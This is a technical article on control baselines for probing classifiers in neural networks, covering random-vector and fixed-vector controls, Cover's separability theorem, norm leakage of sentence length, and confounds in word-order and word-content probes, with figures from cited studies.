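# Control baselines in probing experiments: random vectors, dataset artefacts and what a probe measures

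## What a probe's score can come from

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what information those vectors hold. A language model turns each piece of its input text into a vector, a long list of numbers, at every layer. A classifier trained on labelled examples can often tell from such a list that the word behind it is a verb, which a person can't do by looking at the numbers. The early studies, from about 2015, looked for grammar and word meaning. Researchers now also probe large language models for signs that a model will fail a maths problem, or that it represents a prompt as a test. But a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the property it is meant to detect.

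### The experiment

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, describes a probing experiment in terms of an encoder and a probe. The encoder *f* is the network under study. It turns an input *x* into a vector *h* = *f*(*x*), called the representation, and its weights stay fixed throughout the experiment. The probe *g* is a much smaller model that predicts a label *z* from *h*. The experimenter trains the probe on some labelled examples and scores it on others that were held back. The most common probe is linear. It computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a grid of learned weights and *b* is a list of learned offsets, and predicts the label with the highest result. For a yes-or-no property, the weights amount to a single direction in the space of vectors, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it.

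In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for part of speech. They used the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word carries one of 45 tags. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2 per cent of held-out words correctly. The task depends on the sentence as well as the word, since "love" is a verb in "they love music" but a noun in "love is blind" (an example from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*). Linguists call the vocabulary item "love" a word type and each occurrence of it in a text a token. ELMo gives every token its own vector. Splitting the corpus into training and held-out sentences puts each token in only one of the two sets, but most types appear in both.

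A probe's score depends on the probe, the encoder and the data each was trained on. Belinkov gives a hypothetical score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low, which can't be judged without a comparison.

### Four sources of a score

A probe score like 97.2 can come from class frequencies, words the probe has memorised, cues that correlate with the label in this dataset, and the target property itself.

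A probe can reach high accuracy, the share of correct answers, from class frequencies alone, without using its input. In a dataset of 90 ordinary prompts and 10 test prompts, a classifier that always answers "ordinary" is right 90 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no properties, many researchers therefore report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score from the probe than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The classifier that always answers "ordinary" gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the proportions. AUROC corrects only for class frequencies, so a probe that ranks prompts by length can reach a high AUROC as easily as a high accuracy.

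A probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones, so a training score alone is very weak evidence about the encoder. Testing on held-out data exposes some of this memorising, but not all of it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 probes, each a small neural network. On their training data, 591 of them had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95 per cent of the time. On held-out data, 165 of those 591 still scored 50 per cent or better, and the other 426 scored below 10 per cent.

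Splitting the data does not rule out memorisation, however, because words from the training sentences also appear in the test sentences. The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011) cites a 1993 result by Charniak and colleagues that a tagger is 90 per cent correct if it gives each word its most common tag and ignores the sentence. A probe that can work out which word a vector belongs to could do the same, and a score of 97.2 is less impressive against a baseline of 90 than against zero. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material.

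Researchers disagree about whether memorised words should count against a probe. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also measured how much is left to learn from context. In their data, the part-of-speech tag of an English word carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A fixed vector for each word type leaves 0.39 bits, and the context-sensitive vectors of the language model BERT leave 0.23. In six of their eleven languages, BERT did no better than the fixed vectors. They conclude that part of speech is a poor property to probe for, since most words are hardly ambiguous.

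A probe that relies on a cue has learned a general rule that holds in both the training and test data but is the wrong one for the property being tested. Some cues occur naturally in language. In 95.2 per cent of the tense test sentences that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) collected in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, the tense of the main verb is also the majority tense of the whole sentence, so a probe can succeed by tallying the other verbs. Other cues come from the way researchers assemble their data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell benchmark questions from casual requests. Probes reach nearly 100 per cent on that contrast through the format of the prompts alone.

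A classifier that doesn't use the encoder gives an idea of how well such cues alone can predict the label. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probed the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for whether most of its five attempts at a problem from the MATH benchmark would be right. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.771 for a classifier on weighted word counts and 0.70 for one that used only the length of the problem. For a larger model on the AIME competition problems, the word-count classifier scored higher than the probe, 0.840 to 0.765.

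Subtracting these baselines from the probe's score does not reliably isolate the contribution of the target property, because the sources of the score overlap. When the probe could tag a sentence from a memorised word, it could often tag it from context too, and the total does not show which it used. The difference between 97.2 and 90 is the part of the score that word identity cannot account for, which may be more or less than the part that comes from context.

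### Present, easy to extract, used

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out class frequencies, memorising and cues. The score could still support claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim a probe's score can support is that the vectors contain the information. Pimentel and colleagues show that this claim is nearly trivial for an encoder that reads whole sentences. If no two words in context get the same vector, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does: *I*(*T*; *S*) = *I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)), where *I* is mutual information, *T* the tag, *S* the sentence and *f*(*S*) its vectors. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the equality also holds for an encoder with random weights, as long as its vectors stay distinct.

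Most probing studies aim to show that information is easy to extract. A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum of the representation's features reveals, so its success means that a very simple model can recover the property. That success need not result from the encoder's training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), who work on vision models, start from the classical result that a large enough set of random features lets a linear probe recover almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a probe on an untrained network about 100 units wide achieved a near-perfect score. Belinkov thinks that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to make, but that relative claims about extractability are defensible.

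A probe cannot establish the strongest claim, that the model uses the information. The experimenter fits the probe after the encoder has finished training, and the score does not depend on the encoder's own output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to complete strings of nested brackets, a task where the correct answer depends on which bracket is still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the directions the probe relied on did not hurt the models' performance. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

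Even this does not prove that the model ignores depth, because other interventions in the same study suggest that the depth and distance directions help to compute that attention link. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may hold redundant copies of the same information, so that removing one changes nothing. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found much the same pattern in models that solve Sudoku and mazes, where removing decodable features had about as little effect as removing random ones. Conversely, a model can use a vector even when its probe score is low. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer vectors flipped the model's answer although probes recovered little about the count from them.

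### What an experimenter can take away

Belinkov divides the available comparisons into bounds and controls. A lower bound may be the commonest label, a set of word vectors that ignore context, or the same encoder with random weights. An upper bound may be human performance, the best published system, or a model trained for nothing but the task in question. Controls aim at a particular confounder:

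- A control task gives every word type a random label, so that only memorising can solve it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this one. The design suits properties of words, and it is less clear how to carry it over to sentences.
- A control function *c* strips something, such as context, out of the representation. The experimenter then compares the information before and after: *I*(*z*; *h*) − *I*(*z*; *c*(*h*)). Later work by Zhu and Rudzicz found this almost equivalent to the control task.
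- A control dataset changes what the encoder itself trains on. Every example has the same value of the property, which makes the property useless for the encoder's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could learn to predict the property anyway.

The table sets out the interventions by what they change. "Held-out" and "training" refer to the data on which the experimenter scores the probe.

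| What the experimenter changes | What stays intact | What the score then isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: a fresh random vector for each example | Labels, class proportions, the probe | Class frequencies (held-out); capacity to memorise (training) |
| Representation: one fixed random vector per word type | Word identity, labels | Memorised words, on top of class frequencies |
| Another input to the probe, such as the second word of a pair: random or blank | The remaining inputs, labels | Cues in the remaining inputs |
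| Encoder weights: random | Text, architecture, labels | Whatever is available without training, including word identity and cues |
| Labels: shuffled across examples | Representations, class proportions | Class frequencies (held-out); capacity to memorise (training) |
| Labels: one random label per word type | Representations, word identity, label set | Memorising of words by this probe |
| Direction: random instead of fitted | Representations, labels | Separation along an arbitrary direction |
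| Dataset cue: balanced between the classes or deleted | Encoder, probe, target property | The score without that cue; the drop shows how far the probe relied on it |
| Encoder: left out, with a classifier on surface features of the text | Text, labels | Cues, plus any of the property that shows in the wording |

No single row isolates the target property, so the case for it depends on results that hold up across several rows, and one row cannot replace another. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between vector and label, including links that run through cues. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probed 13 models for which of three states the evidence in a prompt was in. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, where chance is one in three. That rules out class frequencies as the explanation, but accuracy would also have fallen to chance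 if the probe had relied on the length of the evidence.

Comparing a probe with random directions leaves a similar gap. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions separate benchmark prompts from real chat prompts with an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the fitted directions reach 0.7 or more. The fitted directions clearly track some difference between the two sets of prompts, but a direction that tracked prompt format would also beat random ones.

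A probe on an untrained encoder can still use every word and cue in the text, so comparing it with a probe on the trained encoder is a severe test of whether training matters. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a score of 0.586 when probing a trained molecule-generating network for drug-likeness and 0.581 with random weights, so training explains almost none of that score. But similar scores don't always mean that the trained encoder learned nothing about the property. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network with the same word vectors. In their control task, the probe memorised words much more easily from the untrained network, so it probably relied on something else to reach about the same accuracy on ELMo.

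Recent studies therefore combine controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test the link between vector and label, a random compression to 64 numbers to test how much survives when the representation shrinks, and word counts to test for surface cues. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, and requires a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier built from the surface text. The surface-text classifier matters because in several standard datasets for this problem, the seen and unseen texts came from different dates, and a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart by topic and style.

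## Replacing the representation with random vectors

The simplest control in probing replaces the encoder's output with random vectors and keeps the labels and the probe the same. The experimenter draws a random vector for each example, pairs it with the example's real label, and trains the probe on these pairs. The vectors have no connection to the text, so the only thing the probe can learn that helps on held-out examples is how often each label occurs.

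Running this random-vector baseline takes five steps:

1. Draw a new vector for every training example and every held-out example, with as many dimensions as the real representation.
2. Put the numbers on the scale of the real ones. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, draw each number uniformly between the lowest and highest value in the real vectors. They draw the norm, which is the vector's length, from the range of the real norms.
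3. Train the same kind of probe on the same split, with the same learning rate, weight penalty and class weights.
4. Score it on the held-out examples with the same metric.
5. Repeat with new vectors and new starting weights, and report the mean and the spread.

The random vectors should have the same number of dimensions as the representations they replace, because extra dimensions make it easier for a probe to fit the labels by chance. They should also have a similar scale, because a probe trained with a weight penalty or for a fixed number of steps learns less from small inputs than from large ones. Only the overall distribution of norms should match. If each random vector has the same norm as the representation it replaces, it retains some information about that example.

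### The score on held-out data

The experimenter draws the random vector *r* without looking at the label *z*, so *P*(*z* | *r*) = *P*(*z*). If 470 of 600 test prompts are negative, the highest expected accuracy for a probe of any size is therefore the class prior, 78.33 per cent, which it achieves by always answering "negative".

A probe trained on random vectors can easily score below the 78.33 per cent achieved by always answering "negative". If it has fitted noise in the training set, it will answer "positive" for some share *q* of the held-out vectors, regardless of their labels. Its expected accuracy is then 0.7833(1 − *q*) + 0.2167*q*, which is 66.1 per cent when *q* is 0.2167, the true share of positives, and 50 per cent when *q* is 0.5. A random-vector accuracy of 66 per cent is therefore a poor baseline on this dataset, since a constant answer scores 12 points higher. The real probe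 has to beat whichever is higher, the random-vector accuracy or the constant-answer accuracy.

AUROC avoids this problem. The probe's scores for positive and negative examples come from the same distribution, so the expected AUROC is 0.5 for every *q*. Individual runs still vary around that value. With *m* positives and *n* negatives, the standard deviation is √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)), which is 0.029 for 130 positives and 470 negatives. A result between 0.44 and 0.56 is therefore normal for a single run. The average of 50 runs should fall within about 0.008 of 0.5.

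### The score on training data

The same probe may get every label right on its training examples. Thomas Cover gave the conditions for this in a 1965 theorem. There are 2^*N* ways to sort *N* points into two classes, and Cover counted how many of them a flat boundary can achieve. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives a version in which the boundary passes through the origin of an *M*-dimensional space. The count *C*(*N*, *M*) is then twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (*N* − 1 choose *k*) for *k* from 0 to *M* − 1.

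The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the existing points that a boundary can achieve extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary for that labelling can pass through the new point, which is true of *C*(*N*, *M* − 1) labellings. Hence *C*(*N* + 1, *M*) = *C*(*N*, *M*) + *C*(*N*, *M* − 1). The points must be in general position, meaning that no set of *M* or fewer of them is linearly dependent. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical learning theory of structured data* that this is a weak condition, which independent random vectors from many common distributions satisfy with probability 1.

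When *N* is no larger than *M*, the formula gives 2^*N*, so a boundary exists for every possible labelling. Most linear probes also have a bias, which acts as one more dimension and means the boundary need not pass through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) therefore writes the count for *D*-dimensional data as Cover(*N*, *D* + 1). In a plane, a straight line can separate three points under all eight labellings, provided the points are not in a row. For the four corners of a square, this is possible under 14 of the 16 labellings, the exceptions being the two that give diagonally opposite corners the same label.

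BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe with a bias can fit any labelling of up to 769 points. With more points, some labellings become impossible to fit. The probe can still fit more than 99.9 per cent of labellings at 1,400 points, but only half at 1,538, which is twice its number of adjustable values, and fewer than one in ten thousand at 1,700. For a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, such as LLaMA-3.1-8B, the probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half of all labellings at 8,194.

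A perfect training score on a dataset of that size is not evidence about the encoder, because random vectors could have produced the same score. The theorem only establishes that a boundary exists, and a probe with a strong weight penalty may not find it. The training score on random vectors is still useful for measuring how much arbitrary labelling a given probe can fit. On new random vectors, the fitted boundary has no predictive value, and accuracy falls to the class prior or below.

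### Fresh and fixed vectors

"One random vector per example" is ambiguous when the examples are words. The experimenter can draw a new vector for every occurrence of "the", or draw one and reuse it wherever the word appears. Papers call both "random embeddings", but the expected probe scores differ greatly.

With fixed vectors, the probe receives the same 768 numbers for "the" hundreds of times in training, nearly always with the label "determiner", and again in the test set. It can therefore learn each word's usual label. For English part of speech, a complete table of usual labels would score about 90 per cent, according to the 1993 result cited in the previous section. A linear probe may score lower, because Cover's count guarantees that it can fit any labelling only for up to 769 word types at 768 dimensions, and a corpus has many thousands. Fixed random vectors also carry no information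 about similarity between words, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "of". For a word that never occurred in training, a fixed vector is as uninformative as a fresh one.

A classifier can perform well using word identity alone. *No Training Required* (2019) tested sentence encoders on ten standard tasks with every part random, including the vector for each word. One version classified 76.0 per cent of the sentences correctly on SST2, a two-way test of whether a film review is favourable. Pre-trained word vectors improved the best scores by only 5.4 points on average over the ten tasks, with the largest gain, 9.3 points, on SST2. The random vectors contained no information about meaning, but each word kept the same vector throughout, so the classifier could learn which vectors tend to accompany praise. Drawing a new vector for each occurrence of a word would have prevented this and reduced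 the score to the class prior.

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two nouns from their vectors. One noun might name a broader kind of the other, as "bird" does for "robin" (hypernymy), or a part of it, or its opposite. For their control, they drew a random vector for each of the 68,228 tokens rather than for each of the 10,953 word types. Two occurrences of "bird" therefore get different vectors, and the probe cannot recognise the word.

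However, each occurrence appears about 79 times on average across the 2.7 million pairs in Cao and colleagues' main dataset, always with the same random vector. During training, a probe could learn that a particular vector usually belongs to the broader term. This doesn't help it on the test data, because they keep every lemma (the dictionary form of a word) on one side of the split. On held-out pairs, their control works as if every vector were new, and they are right that it measures only the label distribution.

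The control matches the real vectors in dimension but not in scale. All its numbers lie between 0 and 1, so any two of its vectors point in broadly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. This can't raise the probe above chance, but it may affect how often the probe guesses each relation, which in turn affects the metric Cao and colleagues report, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). A probe that guesses a relation at random for a share *q* of the pairs, when the true share is *p*, has an expected F1 of about 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). Chance-level F1 therefore varies with how often the probe guesses each relation, and the practical way to find it is to run the baseline.

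Cao and colleagues subtract the random-vector baseline from their results, which changes the interpretation of several scores. LLaMA's raw F1 for hypernymy is 0.49 and its corrected score is 0.25, so random vectors reached 0.24. The baseline is higher in their test of transitivity, which uses indirect pairs such as "robin" and "animal". That test set contains only hypernymy and its reverse, in equal numbers, and a probe that guessed hypernymy for a random third of the pairs would have an F1 of 0.40. The diffusion language model LLaDA has a corrected score of −0.02 on this test, although its raw F1 of 0.37 could be mistaken for partial success.

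### Noise in the dimensions and noise in the norm

Klubička and Kelleher used the random-vector baseline as part of a larger method for finding where in a vector information is encoded. A vector has a norm and a direction, and the relative sizes of its numbers determine the direction. They probed two kinds of sentence vector. One was the average of the GloVe vectors for the sentence's words, where each word has one fixed vector computed from its co-occurrence with other words. The other was the average of the vectors in BERT's final layer. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

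They compared the probe on real vectors with the same probe under three kinds of noise. They erased the dimensions by replacing each vector with a random one, rescaled to the original's norm. They erased the norm by keeping the original direction and giving the vector a random length. Applying both produces a completely random vector, equivalent to the ordinary baseline. They trained and scored each probe 50 times, computed a 99 per cent confidence interval for the mean, and treated two conditions as different if their intervals did not overlap.

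The ten tasks come from Conneau and colleagues, who built them from sentences of 5 to 28 words in a corpus of books, with 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the AUROC for real vectors and for noise vectors that keep only the norm of the real ones.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Classes | GloVe, real | GloVe, norm only | BERT, real | BERT, norm only |
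|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Number of words, in bins | 6 | .9475 | .5481 | .9733 | .5047 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains | 1,000 | .9974 | .5040 | .9820 | .5013 |
| Tree depth | Levels in the sentence's grammatical tree | 8 | .7799 | .5137 | .7751 | .5004 |
| Top constituents | Sequence of phrases at the top of that tree | 20 | .9512 | .5331 | .9562 | .5093 |
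| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 2 | .5017 | .4990 | .9382 | .5560 |
| Tense | Present or past, for the main verb | 2 | .8632 | .5013 | .9135 | .5007 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 2 | .8114 | .5003 | .9074 | .4992 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | 2 | .7805 | .4994 | .8674 | .5004 |
| Semantic odd man out | Whether a noun or verb is an intruder | 2 | .5291 | .5005 | .6401 | .5272 |
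| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 2 | .5493 | .5003 | .7472 | .5049 |

Completely random vectors scored between .4989 and .5014 on every task for both encoders, including .4999 on GloVe sentence length. The reported 99 per cent intervals for the two-class tasks range from ±.0019 to ±.0024, close to the theoretical value of about ±.0021 for the mean of 50 chance runs on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative test sentences.

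Compared with this baseline, GloVe clearly holds information about nine of the ten properties. The exception is bigram shift, at .5017, which averaged word vectors cannot capture because the average doesn't depend on word order. BERT scores above the baseline on all ten.

Klubička and Kelleher also ran a second baseline, which assigns test labels at random without a probe. They separate the two because a probe on random vectors can still learn the class distribution, unlike a random guesser. This affects accuracy. On the 600 prompts above, random guessing between two labels would score 50 per cent, while a well-regularised probe on random vectors would score 78.33 per cent. The difference disappears under AUROC, where both baselines score .50 in these experiments.

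Conneau and colleagues describe their classes as equal in size, which would make the class prior one divided by the number of classes. But their majority baseline is 20.0 per cent for the six length bins, where equal classes would give 16.7, and 17.9 per cent for the eight tree depths, where equal classes would give 12.5. An experimenter who reports accuracy should therefore count how many test examples have each label.

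### How the norm leaks sentence length

Random vectors that keep only the original norm should score .50 if the norm is unrelated to the label. On GloVe sentence length they score .5481 (±.0013), and erasing the norm as well lowers the score to .5001. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) had already found the reason in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. Averages of word vectors predicted a sentence's length bin with 45 to 65 per cent accuracy, against 20.1 per cent for always guessing the most common bin, even though averaging seems to discard length. One possible explanation was that certain words are typical of long sentences. To test this, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly.

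The remaining cue to sentence length was the norm of the averaged vector, which shrank as sentences grew longer. Suppose the word vectors are independent draws with mean vector *μ* and a total variance of *s*² over all dimensions. The average of *n* of them has an expected squared norm of |*μ*|² + *s*²/*n*. If *μ* is close to zero, the norm falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so the average for a 20-word sentence is about half as long as for a 5-word one. This happens because positive and negative components from different words cancel more completely as the number of words grows. The curve flattens for long sentences, as Adi and colleagues also observed.

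If *μ* is large, the first term dominates and the norm hardly depends on length. Klubička and Kelleher use this to explain why BERT, whose values do not centre on zero, behaves differently from GloVe. The correlation between norm and length bin is −.38 for GloVe and −.10 for BERT. BERT's .5047 on length still counts as above its random baseline of .5003 because the intervals do not overlap, but they do not include length among the properties its norm encodes, which they list as bigram shift, semantic odd man out and top constituents. In the first two tasks, sentences with a disturbed word tend to have shorter vectors.

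Some of these differences are tiny. GloVe's word-content score of .5040 counts as a leak because the random baseline is .5006 and both intervals extend only about .001 on either side. The intervals come from repeated runs on the same sentences with new noise and new starting weights, so they don't measure how much the score would change with another 10,000 sentences. I would therefore put little weight on a gap in the third decimal place. The scores of .5481 for length and .5560 for BERT's bigram shift are too large for this to be a concern, and there is also a mechanism that explains the length result.

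A random vector that copies its example's norm can still encode the sentence's length. Averaging a fresh random vector for each word also encodes length, because the norm of the average falls as the number of words grows, by the formula above, even though no word is recognisable. For a sentence-level probe, the experimenter should replace the averaged vector with a single random vector whose norm does not depend on the example.

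### What beating random vectors leaves open

A probe on real vectors will beat one on random vectors by using any feature of the text that correlates with the label. On Conneau and colleagues' tense task, random vectors would yield 50 per cent accuracy, but their baseline classifier gets 56.5 when given only sentence length and 77.7 when given only weighted word counts. An encoder that preserved word counts but no grammar could therefore beat random vectors by almost 28 points.

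Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) encountered this limit in a later study, *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, which used the same noise method to test whether sentence vectors distinguish idiomatic from literal uses of phrases such as "blow the whistle". They had 1,205 sentences, 749 of them idiomatic, and kept the seven expressions in the test set out of the training set. BERT reached an AUROC of .8411 and GloVe .7485, while random vectors scored .4997 for both. This comparison on held-out expressions rules out class frequencies as an explanation for the BERT and GloVe scores.

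They were still suspicious of the result, because an average of GloVe vectors contains no information about word order or context and should perform poorly on idioms. The dataset does not control for sentence length, which they call a possible strong confounder. GloVe's norm also correlates at −.18 with the idiomatic label, which is consistent with the idiomatic sentences being longer. But the probe scored only .5012 when just the norm was left intact, so it could not use the norm on its own. The random-vector baseline cannot show whether the real probe detected idioms or long sentences, because it would score .50 in either case.

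Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from a random-vector baseline than it can support. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, they labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others", and trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors. The probe reached 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 47 per cent for a control probe trained on random vectors with the same variance. They present the control as a check that the score reflects meaningful information and does not come from "artifacts of the data".

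The control's 47 per cent accuracy is too low a baseline. "Others" makes up 70.1 per cent of the data, so always answering "others" would beat the control by 23 points. The control scores lower because Bei and colleagues weight the classes equally in training, which makes one causality example count about 150 times as much as one from "others". A probe with uninformative inputs then loses accuracy by guessing rare classes. The real probe's lead is 24 points over the constant answer, compared with 47 over the control. The average F1 over the five classes is a fairer comparison under this weighting, and the real probe scores .78 against the control's .20. BERT's vectors clearly contain information that helps to predict these labels.

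The control cannot show whether that information concerns narrative, because it draws a new vector for every labelled item and so cannot show how much of the score comes from recognising words. Pronouns make up 59.9 per cent of the character class and proper nouns another 18.9, so a probe that learned to answer "character" for "he" and "Bingley" would do well on it. The causality class has 25 examples from only seven words, including "therefore" and "because". A fixed random vector for each word would have given the probe word identity and nothing else, and would have been a baseline much harder to beat.

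Some evidence suggests that the probe uses more than a list of words. "For" accounts for 11 of the causality examples and has other labels elsewhere, so a probe that separates its uses must draw on context. But the test set contains only eight causality examples, of which the probe found six, and Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators labelled parallel uses of "for" differently. They also say that their labelling guide ties the categories to parts of speech, and they leave a baseline that uses only part of speech to future work. Without that baseline, the 94 per cent could come from a probe that relies mostly on grammar and vocabulary.

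Random vectors can expose cues in the data when they replace only part of a probe's input. Some probes take several vectors as input, as in Adi and colleagues' test of which of two words comes first in a sentence. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018) replaced the sentence vectors in such tasks with random ones and kept the other inputs real. The classifiers' accuracy fell to chance, which is evidence that the other inputs did not reveal the answer.

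## Replacing the probe's other inputs with random vectors

A probe can test whether a sentence vector encodes word order by predicting which of two words came first in the sentence. Its input is the concatenation [*s*; *w*₁; *w*₂] of the sentence vector *s* and vectors for the two query words. The word vectors alone may be enough to predict the order. For example, "the" usually comes before "dog" in English, so a probe that always predicts "the" for this pair will mostly be right.

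### Four runs of the same probe

To find out which input a score comes from, the experimenter trains the probe four times on the same examples and labels, changing which inputs are random vectors each time. The random vectors should be new for each example, since fixed ones would still identify the query words.

| Run | Sentence vector | Query words | What the held-out score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
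| All real | Real | Real | Everything the probe can extract from the inputs together |
| Random sentence | Random | Real | What the query words predict alone |
| Random query | Real | Random | What the sentence vector predicts when the probe doesn't know which words the question is about |
| Both random | Random | Random | Class frequencies, plus any mistake in the procedure |

The best result for the encoder is a high score when all inputs are real and chance performance in the other three runs. This pattern suggests that the probe has to combine the sentence vector with the query words. If the random-sentence run scores as high as the all-real run, the probe gained nothing from the encoder. Often the random-sentence score is between chance and the all-real score, and then only the difference between the all-real and random-sentence scores can be credited to the encoder.

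If the probe scores high when the query is replaced with a random vector, it can predict the answer from the sentence vector alone. For example, suppose the task is to say whether a given noun performs the action, and the answer is "no" for most passive sentences in the dataset. The probe could then do well with a sentence vector that encodes only whether the sentence is passive. When both inputs are random, the probe should score no higher than the class prior. A higher score suggests a mistake, such as picking the best of many runs on the test set.

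Chance accuracy in all four runs doesn't show that the sentence vector lacks the property, because the probe may be too simple to combine its inputs. A linear probe adds one term for the sentence vector and one for each query word, *a*(*s*) + *b*(*w*₁) + *c*(*w*₂). Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such models additive. Swapping the two query words changes the sum by an amount that does not depend on *s*, so the sentence vector cannot help a linear probe choose between the two orders. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* explains that it uses a probe with a hidden layer because the inputs include query words.

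### Word order from vectors that cannot hold it

Adi and colleagues ran the word-order test on 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. They picked two random query words from each sentence and made two examples, one with the words in their original order and one with the order flipped. Each sentence therefore appears once with each label, so a probe that used only the sentence vector would be right exactly half the time. The query words themselves could still contain a cue to the correct label.

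The study compared two kinds of encoder. One averages the vectors of the words in the sentence. The other is an LSTM, a network that reads the words in sequence, trained to compress a sentence into one vector and then reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The best LSTM reached 91 per cent accuracy. The averaged vectors reached about 70 per cent, although an average cannot record word order.

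When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector in both training and testing, the score for averaged vectors fell by only about 3 points, while the LSTM's fell sharply. Nearly all of the averaged vectors' success had come from typical English word order. Without the sentence, the best guess for any pair of words is their more common order, and the expected accuracy is the share of cases that follow it. For instance, accuracy would be 67 per cent if half the pairs had no preferred order and the other half appeared in one order 84 per cent of the time. The probe can make such guesses even for pairs it hasn't seen, because real word vectors place similar words close together, so what it learns about "the" and "dog" carries over to "a" and "cat".

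The remaining 3 points are not evidence of stored word order either. Adi and colleagues suggest that they arise because the order of two words is correlated with the other words in the sentence. For example, "he" usually comes before "is", but not in a question, and an average of the word vectors can record that the sentence contains a question mark.

In a further experiment, Adi and colleagues removed the usual word-order patterns by randomly shuffling the words of every sentence, then ran the unchanged encoders on the result. Either order of a word pair was now equally likely, so the query words no longer carried any information about the label. Accuracy fell to chance with the averaged vectors but dropped only a little with the LSTM's, which is good evidence that the LSTM's vectors hold word order.

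Shuffled text is unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so part of a drop in score may come from the unfamiliar input. With shuffling, Skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, fell from 81.1 to 76.5 per cent on word order, but it also fell from 82.1 to 68.2 per cent on sentence length, which shuffling doesn't change.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes expressing what is left after a baseline like this as the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that the probe's result covers. The floor is what a restricted set of inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. For word order, the floor is about 67 per cent and the ceiling is 100, because the full sentence determines the answer. The averaged vectors cover 3 of the 33 points, or 9 per cent of the gap. The best LSTM covers about 73 per cent of the gap, if its own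 word vectors give a similar floor.

### Word content and carelessly chosen negatives

Adi and colleagues also tested whether a sentence vector records which words the sentence contains. The probe read the sentence vector and one query word, and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. For positive examples, they took a random word from each sentence. They found that drawing negatives at random from the whole corpus pushes the probe to memorise which words tend to be positive. For example, if an experimenter draws negatives evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, "of" will be a positive thousands of times in 150,000 training sentences and a negative about three times. The probe can then predict that "of" is present without using the sentence.

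They fixed this by drawing each negative from words that are positives elsewhere in the dataset but don't occur in the current sentence. A word is then no longer always positive or always negative, though it may still be one more often than the other. Running the probe with random vectors in place of the sentence vectors would show how much of the cue remains.

A stricter fix is to pair sentences. If sentence A contains the word *a* but not *b*, and sentence B contains *b* but not *a*, the experimenter uses *a* as the positive and *b* as the negative for A, and swaps them for B. Each word then has both labels equally often, so the query word alone doesn't predict the label.

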